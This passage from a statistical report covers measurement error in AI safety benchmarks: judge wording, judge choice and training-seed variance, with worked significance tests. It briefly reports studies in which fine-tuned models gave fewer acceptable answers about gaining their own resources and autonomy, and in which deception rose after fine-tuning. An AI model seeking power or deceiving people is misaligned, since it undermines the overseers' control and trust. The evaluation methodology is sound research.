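The same scaling explains why extra wordings help. Using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many judgments. Using all five wordings, three judges and eight repeats took 120 times as many judgments as one wording and one judge, but cut the error by only another 5%.

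The usual standard error leaves out most of this variation. Across Messing's demonstrations, which also include a multiple-choice exam and human preference votes, it was 40 to 60% smaller than the full standard error. A supporting analysis of the safety data calculated a 95% interval separately from each of the 45 combinations of wording, judge and temperature. The usual intervals were 43% narrower than the corrected ones and contained the average over all combinations 80% of the time, compared with 93% for the corrected intervals.

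*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect of wording. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark once, and a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked all the answers under 12 instructions. Half of the instructions told the judge to split an answer into claims and assess each one, and half told it to apply a rubric to the whole answer. Half of each group also gave the judge the persona of an experienced safety expert. Zhang wrote three phrasings for each of the four combinations and kept the definition of harm the same throughout. DeepSeek V3's failure rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the instruction. Across the six models, the gap between a model's highest and lowest failure rates averaged 13.4 percentage points.

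The number of judges probably explains much of the contrast. When Sonnet is the only judge, the measured wording effect includes anything specific to Sonnet, and in Messing's data nearly all of the wording effect was specific to individual judges.

Zhang's instructions also differed more from each other than Messing's. Messing had a language model paraphrase one instruction and regards the estimate as a lower bound on sensitivity to wording. Zhang also changed the judging method and the persona, which moved the average failure rate by only 2.9 and 1.5 points, respectively. Some near-synonyms had a far bigger effect. DeepSeek V3 failed 20.3% of the time under "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and 37.5% under "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". Zhang suggests that such phrasings induce different levels of strictness,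 but did not test why.

The size of the swing also depends on the requests. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, and their failure rate swung by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. They account for about 10 points of the 12-point swing in the average over the six models. Whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful is open to interpretation, so the judge's verdict depends heavily on the instructions. In Messing's sample, each hazard category supplied only a twelfth of the requests.

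The two papers also report their results on different scales, one as a share of variance and the other as a range. The share depends on how large the other sources of variance are, and the range grows with the number of wordings. For example, twelve draws from a normal distribution span 3.3 standard deviations on average, while five span 2.3.

### What cancels in a comparison

Neither result says yet whether a developer can trust a difference between two variants. Suppose that the developer tests A and B under three wordings, with so many prompts that sampling noise is negligible. The failure rates, in percent, might look like this:

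| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 13.0 | 24.0 | 15.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 9.5 | 21.5 | 12.0 |
| B − A | −3.0 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

Wording matters greatly here, since each variant's rate changes by about 16 points. But it shifts both variants almost equally, and B is about 3 points better each time. Now consider these rates:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
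|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| B − A | −8 | −4 | +3 | −3 |

The average difference is again −3 points. The average of the two variants changes by only 3.5 points from one wording to another, but the third wording reverses their order.

The calculation is the same as for paired prompts, but with wordings in place of prompts. The three differences in the stable example have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.5/√3, or 0.29. With only three differences, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from −4.2 to −1.8 points. In the reversing example, the standard deviation is 5.6 points and the interval runs from −16.8 to +10.8.

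In the mixed model, the shared wording effect cancels out of the difference between the variants, and only the variant × wording interaction adds error. The model therefore has to include that interaction. A random effect for wording alone would give nearly the same standard error in both examples. In *IMMBA*, Di Oliveira, Brom and Weigang fitted a mixed model to ratings of five language models on a customs-classification task. Wording accounted for 7.2% of the variance, but the analysis had no language model × wording term, so it can't show whether any language model's lead depended on the wording.

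The shared effect cancels only if both variants are tested with the same wordings. If one team tests A with wording 1 and another tests B with wording 3, the stable example gives 8% for A and 21.5% for B, so the safer variant looks far worse. Comparing published scores from different evaluation set-ups has the same problem.

For the same reason, a comparison between models would remove about 56% of the total variance in Messing's decomposition, which comes from the judge, wording and wording × judge effects that shift all models alike. A judge's tendency to favour one model would remain. Messing can't isolate this tendency because each item combines a request with one model's answer, which makes it part of the item × judge term.

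Zhang published every model's rate under every instruction, so we can check how much of the variation due to wording cancels when two models are compared. The failure rates of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each have a standard deviation of about 6.1 points across the 12 instructions. If the two rates varied independently, the variance of the gap between them would be about 74 squared points. The actual variance is 5.7, so about 92% of the variance due to wording cancels. The remaining standard deviation of 2.4 points still matters for two models this similar. GLM-5's rate is 1.9 points higher than Sonnet's on average, but the gap ranges from −1.8 to +7.2 points depending on the instruction.

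When two models are far apart, the wording can greatly change the size of the gap without changing which model does better. DeepSeek V3 did worse than GPT-4.1 under every instruction, by 10.1 to 32.3 points. GPT-4.1's failure rate hardly changed, perhaps because few of its answers were borderline. A developer could safely conclude from these data that GPT-4.1 had the lower failure rate on HarmBench with this judge, but any single figure for the improvement would mean little.

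The same issue arises with judges. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied the system × judge interaction on general chat benchmarks, where nine judges scored 42 systems (models with particular prompt set-ups) from 0 to 5. With one judge, the smallest difference significant at the 5% level cannot fall below 1.96 × √(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of the system × judge effect, however many test items are used. This minimum was between 0.40 and 1.09 points, depending on the set of items. The median improvement that Anand recovered from published papers was 0.28 points, which is below even the lowest of these minimums.

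Having judges compare two answers side by side, instead of scoring each separately, helped more than adding judges. It reduced the system × judge variance to about a hundredth of the variance between systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so a developer would have to present every pair in both orders to offset this bias. These benchmarks measure the quality of chat answers, and the results may differ for judgments of harm.

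### How little three wordings reveal

A developer who finds a stable difference across three wordings may want to know how much it would change under a fourth. That depends on the standard deviation of the difference across wordings, and three wordings give a very poor estimate of it.

If the differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and n of them have a sample standard deviation s, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For n = 3, the middle 95% of that distribution lies between 0.0506 and 7.38. Solving for σ gives limits of s√(2/7.38) and s√(2/0.0506), or 0.52 and 6.3 times the estimate. Other numbers of wordings give these limits:

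| Wordings | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 31.9 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

In the stable example, the estimated standard deviation of 0.5 points is compatible with a true value anywhere between 0.26 and 3.1. If the true value were 3.1 points and the average difference were −3, about one wording in six would favour A. The interval from −4.2 to −1.8 for the average difference is still valid, because the multiplier of 4.30 already allows for the poor estimate of the variance. However, the interval does not give a range for the result under the next wording.

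Software that uses 1.96 regardless of the number of wordings makes no such allowance. In Messing's simulations, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 80 to 90% of the time when a factor such as wording had few levels. Intervals from a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data sets from the fitted model, contained it 95% of the time. Small designs also produce many variance estimates of exactly zero, which make standard errors and p-values misleading. In a pilot on political ideology ratings with 30 items and three wordings, these zero estimates contributed to a projected variance that was about 25% too low.

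A zero can also come from a technical fault. When Anand asked judges to score the same answers repeatedly, the service that passed on the requests returned a stored copy of the earlier response in 99.8% of cases. The judges appeared perfectly consistent until Anand noticed the repeated response identifiers.

### Fixed or random, with only a few levels

Some developers do not need to generalize over wordings. If a contract or regulator prescribes the judge's instructions, the wording is fixed, and the variant × wording interaction adds no error to the result. Treating three wordings as fixed also excludes this interaction from the error, and gives a precise average that holds only for those three.

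A claim about any reasonable wording requires treating wording as a random effect and testing more than a handful of wordings. With three wordings, the average difference has to be about 2.5 times the standard deviation across wordings to be significant at the 5% level. With 12, 0.64 times is enough. Rejudging existing answers costs far less than training another checkpoint, so most teams can afford to use ten or more judge instructions.

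The wordings also have to be plausible draws from one population. Zhang's 12 instructions are not, at least for the gap between GLM-5 and Sonnet. Under the six instructions that split an answer into claims, GLM-5's failure rate averaged 3.75 points higher than Sonnet's. Under the six with a rubric for the whole answer, the average gap was 0.05 points. Sonnet judged its own answers as well as GLM-5's, which may have contributed. The overall gap of 1.9 points doesn't describe the result under either method. It would be better to model the judging method as fixed, with its own variant × method effect, and only the phrasing within each method as random.

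The population of judges is hard to define. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak one, an outdated one and a second copy of one model served through a different provider. Based on all nine, 25 judges would be needed to reach a conventional level of reliability on the chat benchmark MT-Bench with 30 questions. Based on the six current judges alone, five would be enough. Messing found a similar dependence on the choice of judges in a check on 24 safety items. The item × judge interaction made up 24% of the variance for the original three judges but 61% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger judges therefore do not necessarily agree more, and a variance estimated from one panel may be badly wrong for another.

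Messing compromises on judges by giving the mixed model fixed judge effects but still including the spread among the three judges, divided by three, in the projected variance. That spread would add no error to a claim about only those three judges. If the claim is about judges in general, the estimated spread is too small on average, because Messing divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two. The 43.8% share is best read as a measure of how sensitive the score is to the choice among these judges.

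With two or three judges, it is safer to treat them as fixed, include a variant × judge interaction and report the difference between A and B for each judge. Every judge should see every wording, because otherwise a judge can look strict because of the instructions it was given. In Zhang's supplementary experiment, three judge models each received a different set of instructions. GLM-5 had the highest average failure rate, 14.2%, so it looked strictest. But it had received the four instructions under which Sonnet was also strictest, and Sonnet's average under those four was higher, at 17.0%.

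If all the judges favour B, the result does not depend on which one the developer picked. The judges may still share a bias, such as mistaking B's polite but detailed answers for refusals, and averaging over them cannot remove it. That requires an outside standard, such as human labels. Zhang had none, so could not tell whether 13.3% or 37.5% was closer to the truth for DeepSeek V3. Zhang proposes having people label a sample of the disputed answers. In a comparison of A and B, the answers to label first are those where changing the judge or wording alters the gap between the two variants.

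## Two training recipes, each run with several seeds

Comparing the safety of two training recipes requires several training runs of each, because testing a single run with more prompts, wordings or judges can't show how much runs of the same recipe differ.

Chang and colleagues measured this variation in October 2026 with their 150 models. They used 25 data recipes, which are ways of collecting and filtering pretraining text, and ran pretraining three times on each to produce 75 base models of 1 billion parameters. Each base model then received the same safety training in two post-training runs with different seeds. They measured each final model's average non-refusal rate over 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate between models (95% interval 12 to 70%), the base model within its recipe for 32% (16 to 59%), and the post-training seed for 19%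 (11 to 37%).

So about half of the variation between these models came from chance in training. The intervals are wide because 25 recipes are too few to estimate a variance precisely. The shares also depend on what the researchers measured. On harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake, the recipe accounted for only 12% of the variation and the base model for 72%.

Standard deviations in points are more useful for planning:

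| Prompts and judge | SD between recipes | SD between base models | SD between post-training seeds | Standard error with one model | Smallest design for 2 points | Smallest design for 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, WildGuard | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.44 | 3 × 1 | 12 × 1 |
| Jailbreaks, Qwen3Guard | 1.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.02 | 3 × 1 | 10 × 1 |
| Harmless prompts, WildGuard | 1.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 4.51 | 6 × 1 | 19 × 2 |

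WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are the judge models. A design of 3 × 1 means three base models with one post-training run each, and the standard error is that of one recipe's average rate. The squared standard error is the base-model variance divided by the number of base models, plus the post-training variance divided by the total number of post-trained models. Repeating only post-training, which takes less compute than training a base model, doesn't average out the variation between base models, so four post-training runs on one base model give a standard error of 2.93 points, while single runs on two base models give 2.43.

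These figures use labels from the judge, WildGuard, which counts many refusals as compliance. The average non-refusal rate was 52.8% by WildGuard's labels and 27.8% after correction against human labels. The correction roughly halves every recipe's rate, so it would also roughly halve the standard deviations and the differences that a developer hopes to detect.

Comparing two recipes requires estimating both, which multiplies the standard error by √2. With one model per recipe, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, more than the typical difference between two of these recipes. Chang and colleagues found that comparing one model per recipe ranked two recipes in the opposite order to their six-model averages 23.4% of the time. For pairs of recipes at least 2 points apart, this still happened 14.8% of the time.

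### Seeds in fine-tuning

Most developers start from an existing model and vary only the later training, where each run takes less compute. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary instruction datasets, five times each with different seeds. They measured the share of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the setting where scores varied most, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. With five runs, a 9-point range suggests a standard deviation near 4 points. That overstates the typical seed effect, because it comes from the most variable of many settings and includes some random variation from sampling the answers.

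Fraser and colleagues' main finding is that fine-tuning made both open models more harmful on both datasets, by much more than the results varied across seeds. Sampling temperature had a smaller effect. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a higher temperature, but the ranges over seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one run at each temperature could have concluded the opposite. Fraser and colleagues ask researchers to estimate uncertainty whenever they claim that one model is "safer" than another, and suggest that reviewers weigh the value of five runs of one model against that of one run each of five models.

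Two runs can reveal a large seed effect but cannot rule one out. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on subtly harmful medical advice. The model then gave fewer acceptable answers to questions about expanding its own resources and autonomy, with a drop of 12.1 points for one seed and 12.4 for another. The estimated standard deviation across seeds is only 0.2 points, but with two observations its 95% upper limit is 31.9 times the estimate, or 6.8 points. In the same study, the shift in the model's activations on some traits differed between seeds by up to about 20% of its full size, while resampling the test prompts changed it by only 1 to 3%. Kaplan warns that error bars based on the prompts alone overstate the precision of such measurements.

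Even a large gap between runs is hard to interpret when the test has very few prompts. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) trained one safety configuration twice and got refusal rates of 20% and 40% after an attack. The test had ten prompts, so the runs differed by only two refusals, which sampling alone could easily produce.

### Eight checkpoints and two p-values

Suppose the developer trains recipes A and B with four seeds each. Every checkpoint answers the same 200 prompts five times, which gives 1,000 answers per checkpoint and 4,000 per recipe. The failure rates, in percent, are:

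| Recipe | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 11 | 5 | 8 |

The quickest analysis pools the answers. A has 440 harmful answers out of 4,000 and B has 320, and the formula for two proportions gives:

```
standard error = √(0.11 × 0.89/4,000 + 0.08 × 0.92/4,000) = 0.65 points
z = 3/0.65 = 4.6,   p ≈ 0.000005
```

B's third run failed 11% of the time, more often than two of A's runs, so this evidence for B's recipe is not as overwhelming as it looks.

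The pooled test treats each recipe's 4,000 answers as independent draws from that recipe. But the 1,000 answers from one checkpoint all come from the same training run, so they are closer to one observation of the recipe than to 1,000. The test can show only whether these eight checkpoints, averaged within each recipe, differ in how often they produce harmful answers. The averages very probably do differ, but they would also differ if the two recipes were identical and A had drawn worse seeds.

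Sampling more answers makes the mismatch worse. With 500 answers per prompt instead of five, z would grow to 46, but the extra answers would provide no new information about a ninth checkpoint. Treating the prompt as the unit, the usual remedy for repeated answers, does not help either. With the prompt and answer variances invented for this report's first example, it would raise the standard error to 0.86 points, which still would not include variation between seeds.

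A test about recipes has to use the variation between runs of one recipe. A's four rates deviate from their average by 3, −1, 1 and −3 points, and B's by 1, −1, 3 and −3. The squares add up to 20 for each recipe. With four runs and one estimated average, each recipe contributes three degrees of freedom, six in all:

```
variance between runs = (20 + 20)/6 = 6.67,   SD = 2.58 points
standard error        = √(6.67/4 + 6.67/4) = 1.83 points
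t = 3/1.83 = 1.64 on 6 degrees of freedom,   p = 0.15
```

The 95% interval for B's advantage runs from −1.5 to 7.5 points. It uses a multiplier of 2.45 because the variance is estimated with six degrees of freedom and is therefore uncertain. B may well be the better recipe, but differences of this size are common between two identical recipes with four runs each. A permutation test of the same eight numbers gives a p-value of 0.20.

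The two standard errors differ by a factor of 2.8. For a claim about the recipe, 4,000 answers from four checkpoints provide only about as much information as 515 independent answers. If the recipes were equally safe and runs varied this much, the pooled test would be significant at the 5% level about 48% of the time.

The simplest way to avoid the error is to average the results within each seed before testing, which works for any number of lower levels. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026), a study of an alternative method for training image classifiers, did this in some experiments that had three random feedback settings per training seed. It averaged the three results and counted each seed as one observation.

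The t-test on run averages accounts for variation across training runs, but its result applies only to these 200 prompts. All four checkpoints of a recipe share its variant × prompt effects, so these effects don't appear as variation between runs. If σ²_vp is 40, as in the first section, the missing term 2σ²_vp/P adds 0.4 to the squared standard error of 3.33, raising the standard error from 1.83 to 1.93 points. A mixed model fitted to all 8,000 answers, with random effects for seeds, prompts and their interactions, accounts for both sources of uncertainty. With 200 prompts and four seeds, most of the uncertainty comes from the seeds, so the simple t-test gives nearly the same standard error.

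### Why the likelihood-ratio test is too optimistic

Software for mixed models often offers a likelihood-ratio test for the variant effect instead of a t-test. Applied to the eight averages, it compares two models. The null model gives both recipes a common average of 9.5%, and the squared deviations from it add up to 58. The alternative gives each recipe its own average, which reduces the sum to 40. With normal errors and maximum likelihood, twice the difference in log-likelihood is the number of observations times the logarithm of the ratio:

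```
LR = 8 × ln(58/40) = 2.97
```

If the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. That gives a p-value of 0.085, compared with 0.15 from the t-test. Both tests use the same eight numbers, and one statistic can be calculated from the other, since LR = 8 × ln(1 + t²/6). The p-values differ only because the tests use different distributions to calculate them.

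The t-test is right here, provided the run averages are roughly normal. The chi-squared distribution is an approximation for large samples, in which the variance between runs is practically known. Eight checkpoints leave it very uncertain. Maximum likelihood also underestimates it, dividing 40 by eight rather than six. The likelihood-ratio test rejects at the nominal 5% level whenever LR exceeds 3.84. Converting that threshold back into a value of t shows how often it would happen with two equally safe recipes:

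| Runs per recipe | True false-positive rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 10% |
| 12 | 6% |

The recipe difference β can be positive or negative, so zero is not at the edge of its range. The error comes entirely from the small number of runs, so it shrinks with more runs but not with more prompts or answers. A developer who prefers to keep the mixed model can have the software run a t-test with degrees of freedom estimated by the Satterthwaite or Kenward-Roger method. In a balanced design with a seed effect and a residual, both methods give the six degrees of freedom used above.

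### How many seeds to plan for

The variance of 6.67 between run averages includes some noise from the answers. A rate near 10% from 1,000 independent answers has a variance of about 0.86 squared points. Subtracting it leaves 5.8, so the training seed itself has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. (The answers to one prompt are not quite independent, but using the first section's components instead changes the result very little.)

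To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference with a two-sided 5% test, a study needs a standard error small enough that the difference is 2.8 times as large. Kaplan uses the same multiple to state the smallest drift that a test can reliably find. It is the sum of 1.96, for significance, and 0.84, for the 80%. For a difference of 3 points and n runs per recipe:

```
2 × 6.67/n = (3/2.8)²,   so n = 11.6
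```

The developer needs about 12 seeds per recipe, three times as many as in the example. The formula treats the variance as known. With the t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the variance, 12 runs per recipe give 78% power and 13 give just over 80%. Four runs per recipe had only about a 28% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference, so the p-value of 0.15 is only weak evidence against B. Four runs could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more.

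As a rough rule, the number of runs needed per recipe is 16 times the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Sampling more answers hardly reduces the number of runs needed. Even with unlimited answers to every prompt, the variance would only fall from 6.67 to 5.8, and the required runs per recipe from 11.6 to about 10.

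The weak point of this plan is its estimate of the standard deviation. With six degrees of freedom, an estimate of 2.58 points is compatible with a true value from 1.7 to 5.7, so the number of seeds needed ranges from 5 to 56. Other measurements can narrow this range. If both recipes include pretraining from scratch and vary as much as the models of Chang and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 3.44 points, each recipe needs about 21 runs. If only the post-training seed varies, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, each needs about 8. But those models complied with roughly half of the jailbreaks by the judge's count, and a model that fails on 10% of requests may vary less.

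If the developer runs four seeds, gets a p-value of 0.15, and adds seeds until it falls below 0.05, the ordinary p-value no longer applies, because each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. The developer can instead fix the number of seeds beforehand, or use the first four runs only to estimate the variance and test the difference on new runs.

### Starting both recipes from the same base models

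Many teams can't do twelve training runs per recipe, but they can avoid some of the variation. If A and B differ only in post-training, the developer can apply both recipes to each of four base models, so that the random effects A and B share from the same base model cancel out of the difference.

Suppose each column of the table above had come from one base model. The differences between A and B are 5, 3, 1 and 3 points. They still average 3, but their standard deviation is only 1.63, so the standard error is 0.82 points. The t-statistic is 3.67 on three degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.035 instead of 0.15.

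Pairing helps here because the two rows have a correlation of 0.8. But four differences leave only three degrees of freedom instead of six, which raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 2.45 to 3.18. The paired interval is typically narrower only if the correlation exceeds about 0.4 with four base models, or about 0.1 with twelve.

The runs must actually be paired in training. If the eight runs were independent and the developer merely listed them in this order, the second p-value would be meaningless. Using the same seed number for both recipes, such as 42, gives almost none of the benefit of sharing a checkpoint. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, which fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, leaving only hardware, software and tiny numerical differences. After safety training, prompt-by-prompt non-refusal rates correlated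 at 0.985 between models built on the same base model, 0.844 between models from repeated runs of one seed, and 0.814 between models from different seeds.

How much sharing helps depends on whether a base model's effect carries over from one recipe to the other. With the standard deviations of 2.7 and 2.1 points from the 150 models, a comparison of one run each has a standard error of 4.8 points with separate base models. With a shared base model, the standard error would be 3.0 points if the base model's effect were identical under both recipes. Another experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that it may not be. They replaced the safety examples in the post-training data with other public ones and applied both versions to the same three base models. Across the two versions, the prompt-by-prompt correlation was 0.558 for models that shared a base model and 0.470 for models that did not,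 so evidently only part of a base model's particular weaknesses carried over. These correlations concern individual prompts, so they don't directly measure how much of the average rate carries over. The paired t-test accounts for partial carryover automatically, because a base model that responds differently to the two recipes increases the spread of the differences.

Recipes that differ only late in pretraining can share a starting point too. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, split one partly trained 1-billion-parameter model into branches that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining text. One branch was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety-related text. Both then went through identical instruction tuning and preference training with three seeds. After instruction tuning, the two branches refused harmful requests about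 equally often. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch, averaged over three test sets.

The difference of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of 0.9 across the three seeds. With two degrees of freedom, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 10.4 points, so three seeds were plenty for an effect this large. But the seeds varied only the stages after the branches were trained on different texts, so the interval doesn't cover a second run of the late pretraining or a different starting checkpoint. Matching seed numbers brought no clear gain. The paired differences varied more than they would have with unrelated seeds on one test set, and less on another.

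### When only one run is affordable

A developer who runs each recipe only once can't estimate the seed variance from those runs. To make a claim about the recipes, the developer has to use an estimate from another source or state how small the variance would have to be for the claim to hold.

The second option is easy to calculate. In the first example of this report, the gap was 3 points and its standard error for the two checkpoints was 1.06 points. For the gap to be significant at the 5% level, the total standard error must stay below 3/1.96, or 1.53 points, so the seed standard deviation can be at most 0.8 points. Readers can compare this limit with the 2.1 points that Chang and colleagues measured for post-training seeds alone.

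With a borrowed standard deviation of 3.44 points per model, a gap between two single runs would have to reach 9.5 points to be distinguished from seed noise. Some safety interventions have effects that large. When Chang and colleagues changed the safety examples, the average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25% on their main data recipe, and by 14 and 16 points on two others. One run of each version would probably have shown an effect this large, but would not reliably show an improvement of 2 or 3 points.

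*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, sorts single-seed claims in a similar way. It accepts one seed when a single trial can bound how much a quantity varies, as with a measurement averaged over many prompts with little spread between them. It rejects one seed for a 2-point gain in accuracy from training, and for any claim that a method is stable across runs. The exception is narrow, because even a very precise measurement of one checkpoint doesn't show how far the next one will be from it.

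Teams that can do a few extra runs, but only one of the new recipe, can repeat the old one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calls these reruns the control condition, because they show how much results vary when nothing has changed. Suppose A's four runs have an average failure rate of 11% and a standard deviation of 2.58 points, and B has a single run. The standard error of the difference is 2.58 × √(1 + 1/4), or 2.9 points. With three degrees of freedom, the gap must exceed 9.2 points, so B's run would have to fail on fewer than 2% of answers. Even this threshold assumes that B varies as much from run to run as A does.

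Spreading single runs over several starting models is often a better use of the money. If a developer applies both recipes once to each of eight different base models, the eight differences include both seed noise and real variation between the models. A paired t-test with seven degrees of freedom is then a valid test of the average effect on models like these. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) has data with this structure. It fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets, once for each of the 104 combinations, to see which harmful behaviours appeared. The paper acknowledges that its intervals omit the variation between fine-tuning runs. A high rate for one model on one dataset may therefore be due to the seed, but the rise in deception, which was particularly consistent across the models, is based on many separate runs.

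## Testing whether training seeds add any variance

The eight checkpoints in the previous section varied far more than sampling noise could explain, but results are often less clear. Suppose another evaluator trains two recipes with four seeds each, has every checkpoint answer the same 200 prompts five times, and gets these failure rates, in percent:

| Recipe | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
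|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.3 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 11 |
| B | 9.3 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 8 |

Even if every run of a recipe had the same underlying failure rate, the measured rates would differ a little because of chance in the sampled answers and each checkpoint's weak spots on particular prompts. With the variances invented in the first section, this noise has a variance of 40/200 + 480/1,000, or 0.68 squared points. The evaluator tests whether the seeds add variance beyond this noise. In the mixed model, the null hypothesis is σ²_seed = 0.

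The squared deviations from the two recipe averages add up to 7.34. Dividing by six degrees of freedom gives a variance between runs of 1.22, and dividing that by the noise variance gives F = 1.22/0.68 = 1.8. The REML estimate of σ²_seed is the difference, 1.22 − 0.68 = 0.54, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.74 points between runs.

A likelihood-ratio test compares this fit with one in which σ²_seed is zero. Let v be the total variance of a checkpoint's rate around its recipe's average, so that v is 0.68 under the null hypothesis and larger otherwise. Apart from a constant, twice the restricted log-likelihood is −6 ln v − 7.34/v, which is highest at v = 7.34/6. Subtracting its value at v = 0.68 gives the restricted likelihood-ratio statistic:

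```
RLR = 6(F − 1 − ln F)   if F > 1,   otherwise 0
    = 6 × (1.8 − 1 − 0.588) = 1.27
```

The formula treats the noise variance as known. This is nearly true here, because the evaluator can estimate it from the results on individual prompts with 6 × 199 = 1,194 degrees of freedom.

The evaluator needs a p-value for 1.27. The usual chi-squared distribution gives 0.26, the standard correction for variances gives 0.13, and an exact calculation gives 0.095. None is below 0.05, but the choice of method can change the conclusion. With F = 2.1, the three p-values would be 0.14, 0.07 and 0.05.

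### Wilks' theorem and the edge of the range

The figure of 0.26 relies on a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. The theorem applies to a null model that fixes r parameters of a larger model. If the null model is true and the sample is large, twice the difference between the two models' maximized log-likelihoods approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r degrees of freedom.

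For a single parameter, the log-likelihood is roughly a parabola near its maximum, so the statistic is close to the squared distance between the estimate and the null value, measured in standard errors. In large samples that distance follows a standard normal distribution, so its square follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

*Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (Brazzale and Mameli, 2023) lists the conditions behind this argument. Different parameter values must imply different distributions of the data, and the range of possible data must not depend on the parameters. The log-likelihood must be smooth, and its slope at the true value must average zero and have a variance equal to the Fisher information. Finally, the true value must lie in the interior of the permitted range. A variance of zero violates this last condition because variances cannot be negative,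 which puts zero at the edge of the range.

The violation matters because the estimate can then miss in only one direction. Imagine an estimator of σ²_seed that may go negative, and let Z be this estimate divided by its standard error. If σ²_seed is zero and the sample is large, Z is approximately standard normal. The mixed model does not permit negative variances, so it replaces every negative estimate with zero:

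```
Z > 0 (half the time):   estimate positive,   statistic = Z²
Z ≤ 0 (half the time):   estimate zero,       statistic = 0

P(statistic > c) = P(Z > √c) = ½ · P(chi-squared(1) > c)     for c > 0
```

In the second case the two models have the same fit, so their log-likelihoods are equal. The statistic therefore follows a 50:50 mixture of a point mass at zero and a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

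For a 5% test, c is the value that a chi-squared(1) variable exceeds 10% of the time, which is 2.71 instead of 3.84. The naive p-value of any positive statistic is twice the correct value, so 0.26 becomes 0.13. The correction resembles the one-sided test for β in the first section, since a variance can't be negative. An evaluator who kept the 3.84 threshold would get false positives in 2.5% of large studies instead of 5%, and would miss more real seed effects.

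Herman Chernoff obtained this mixture in 1954 for a test of which side of a smooth surface a parameter lies on. In 1987, Self and Liang extended the theory to true values at the edge of the permitted range, such as a variance of zero. Stram and Lee applied this theory to linear mixed models in 1994.

### Why the mixture fails with eight checkpoints

The argument for the mixture holds only if the estimate is as likely to fall below zero as above it, which isn't the case with eight checkpoints. If seeds have no effect, 6F follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom. That distribution is skewed, with more than half its values below its mean of six. REML estimates the seed variance as zero whenever F is below 1, which happens 58% of the time. ML divides the squared deviations by eight instead of six, so it estimates zero 76% of the time.

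The same calculation for other numbers of seeds shows how slowly the problem disappears. The last two columns give the true false-positive rate of a test that uses the 2.71 threshold:

| Seeds per recipe | REML estimates zero | ML estimates zero | False positives, REML | False positives, ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 86% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 58% | 76% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 54% | 65% | 4.1% | 2.2% |
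| 50 | 52% | 58% | 4.5% | 3.4% |

All the error rates are below the nominal 5%, so an evaluator who uses the mixture will conclude too rarely that seeds matter. The problem is worse under ML. For the eight failure rates above, the ordinary likelihood-ratio statistic is only 0.40, and the mixture gives a p-value of 0.26 instead of 0.13.

The skew also explains why 0.13 is too high in the example. If negative variance estimates were allowed, an F of 0.48 would produce the same statistic as an F of 1.8. Under the null hypothesis, F falls below 0.48 about 17.7% of the time and above 1.8 about 9.5% of the time. Together these make 27%, so the naive figure of 0.26 is about right for departures in both directions. The mixture halves that figure to get 0.13, but only about a third of the total probability is on the upper side.

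A small number of seeds is one of two obstacles. Crainiceanu and Ruppert (2004), in *Likelihood ratio tests in linear mixed models with one variance component*, point out that Self and Liang's theory applies to a linear mixed model only if the data divide into many independent and identically distributed blocks. A medical study with hundreds of patients, each measured several times, usually meets this condition because each patient is a block.

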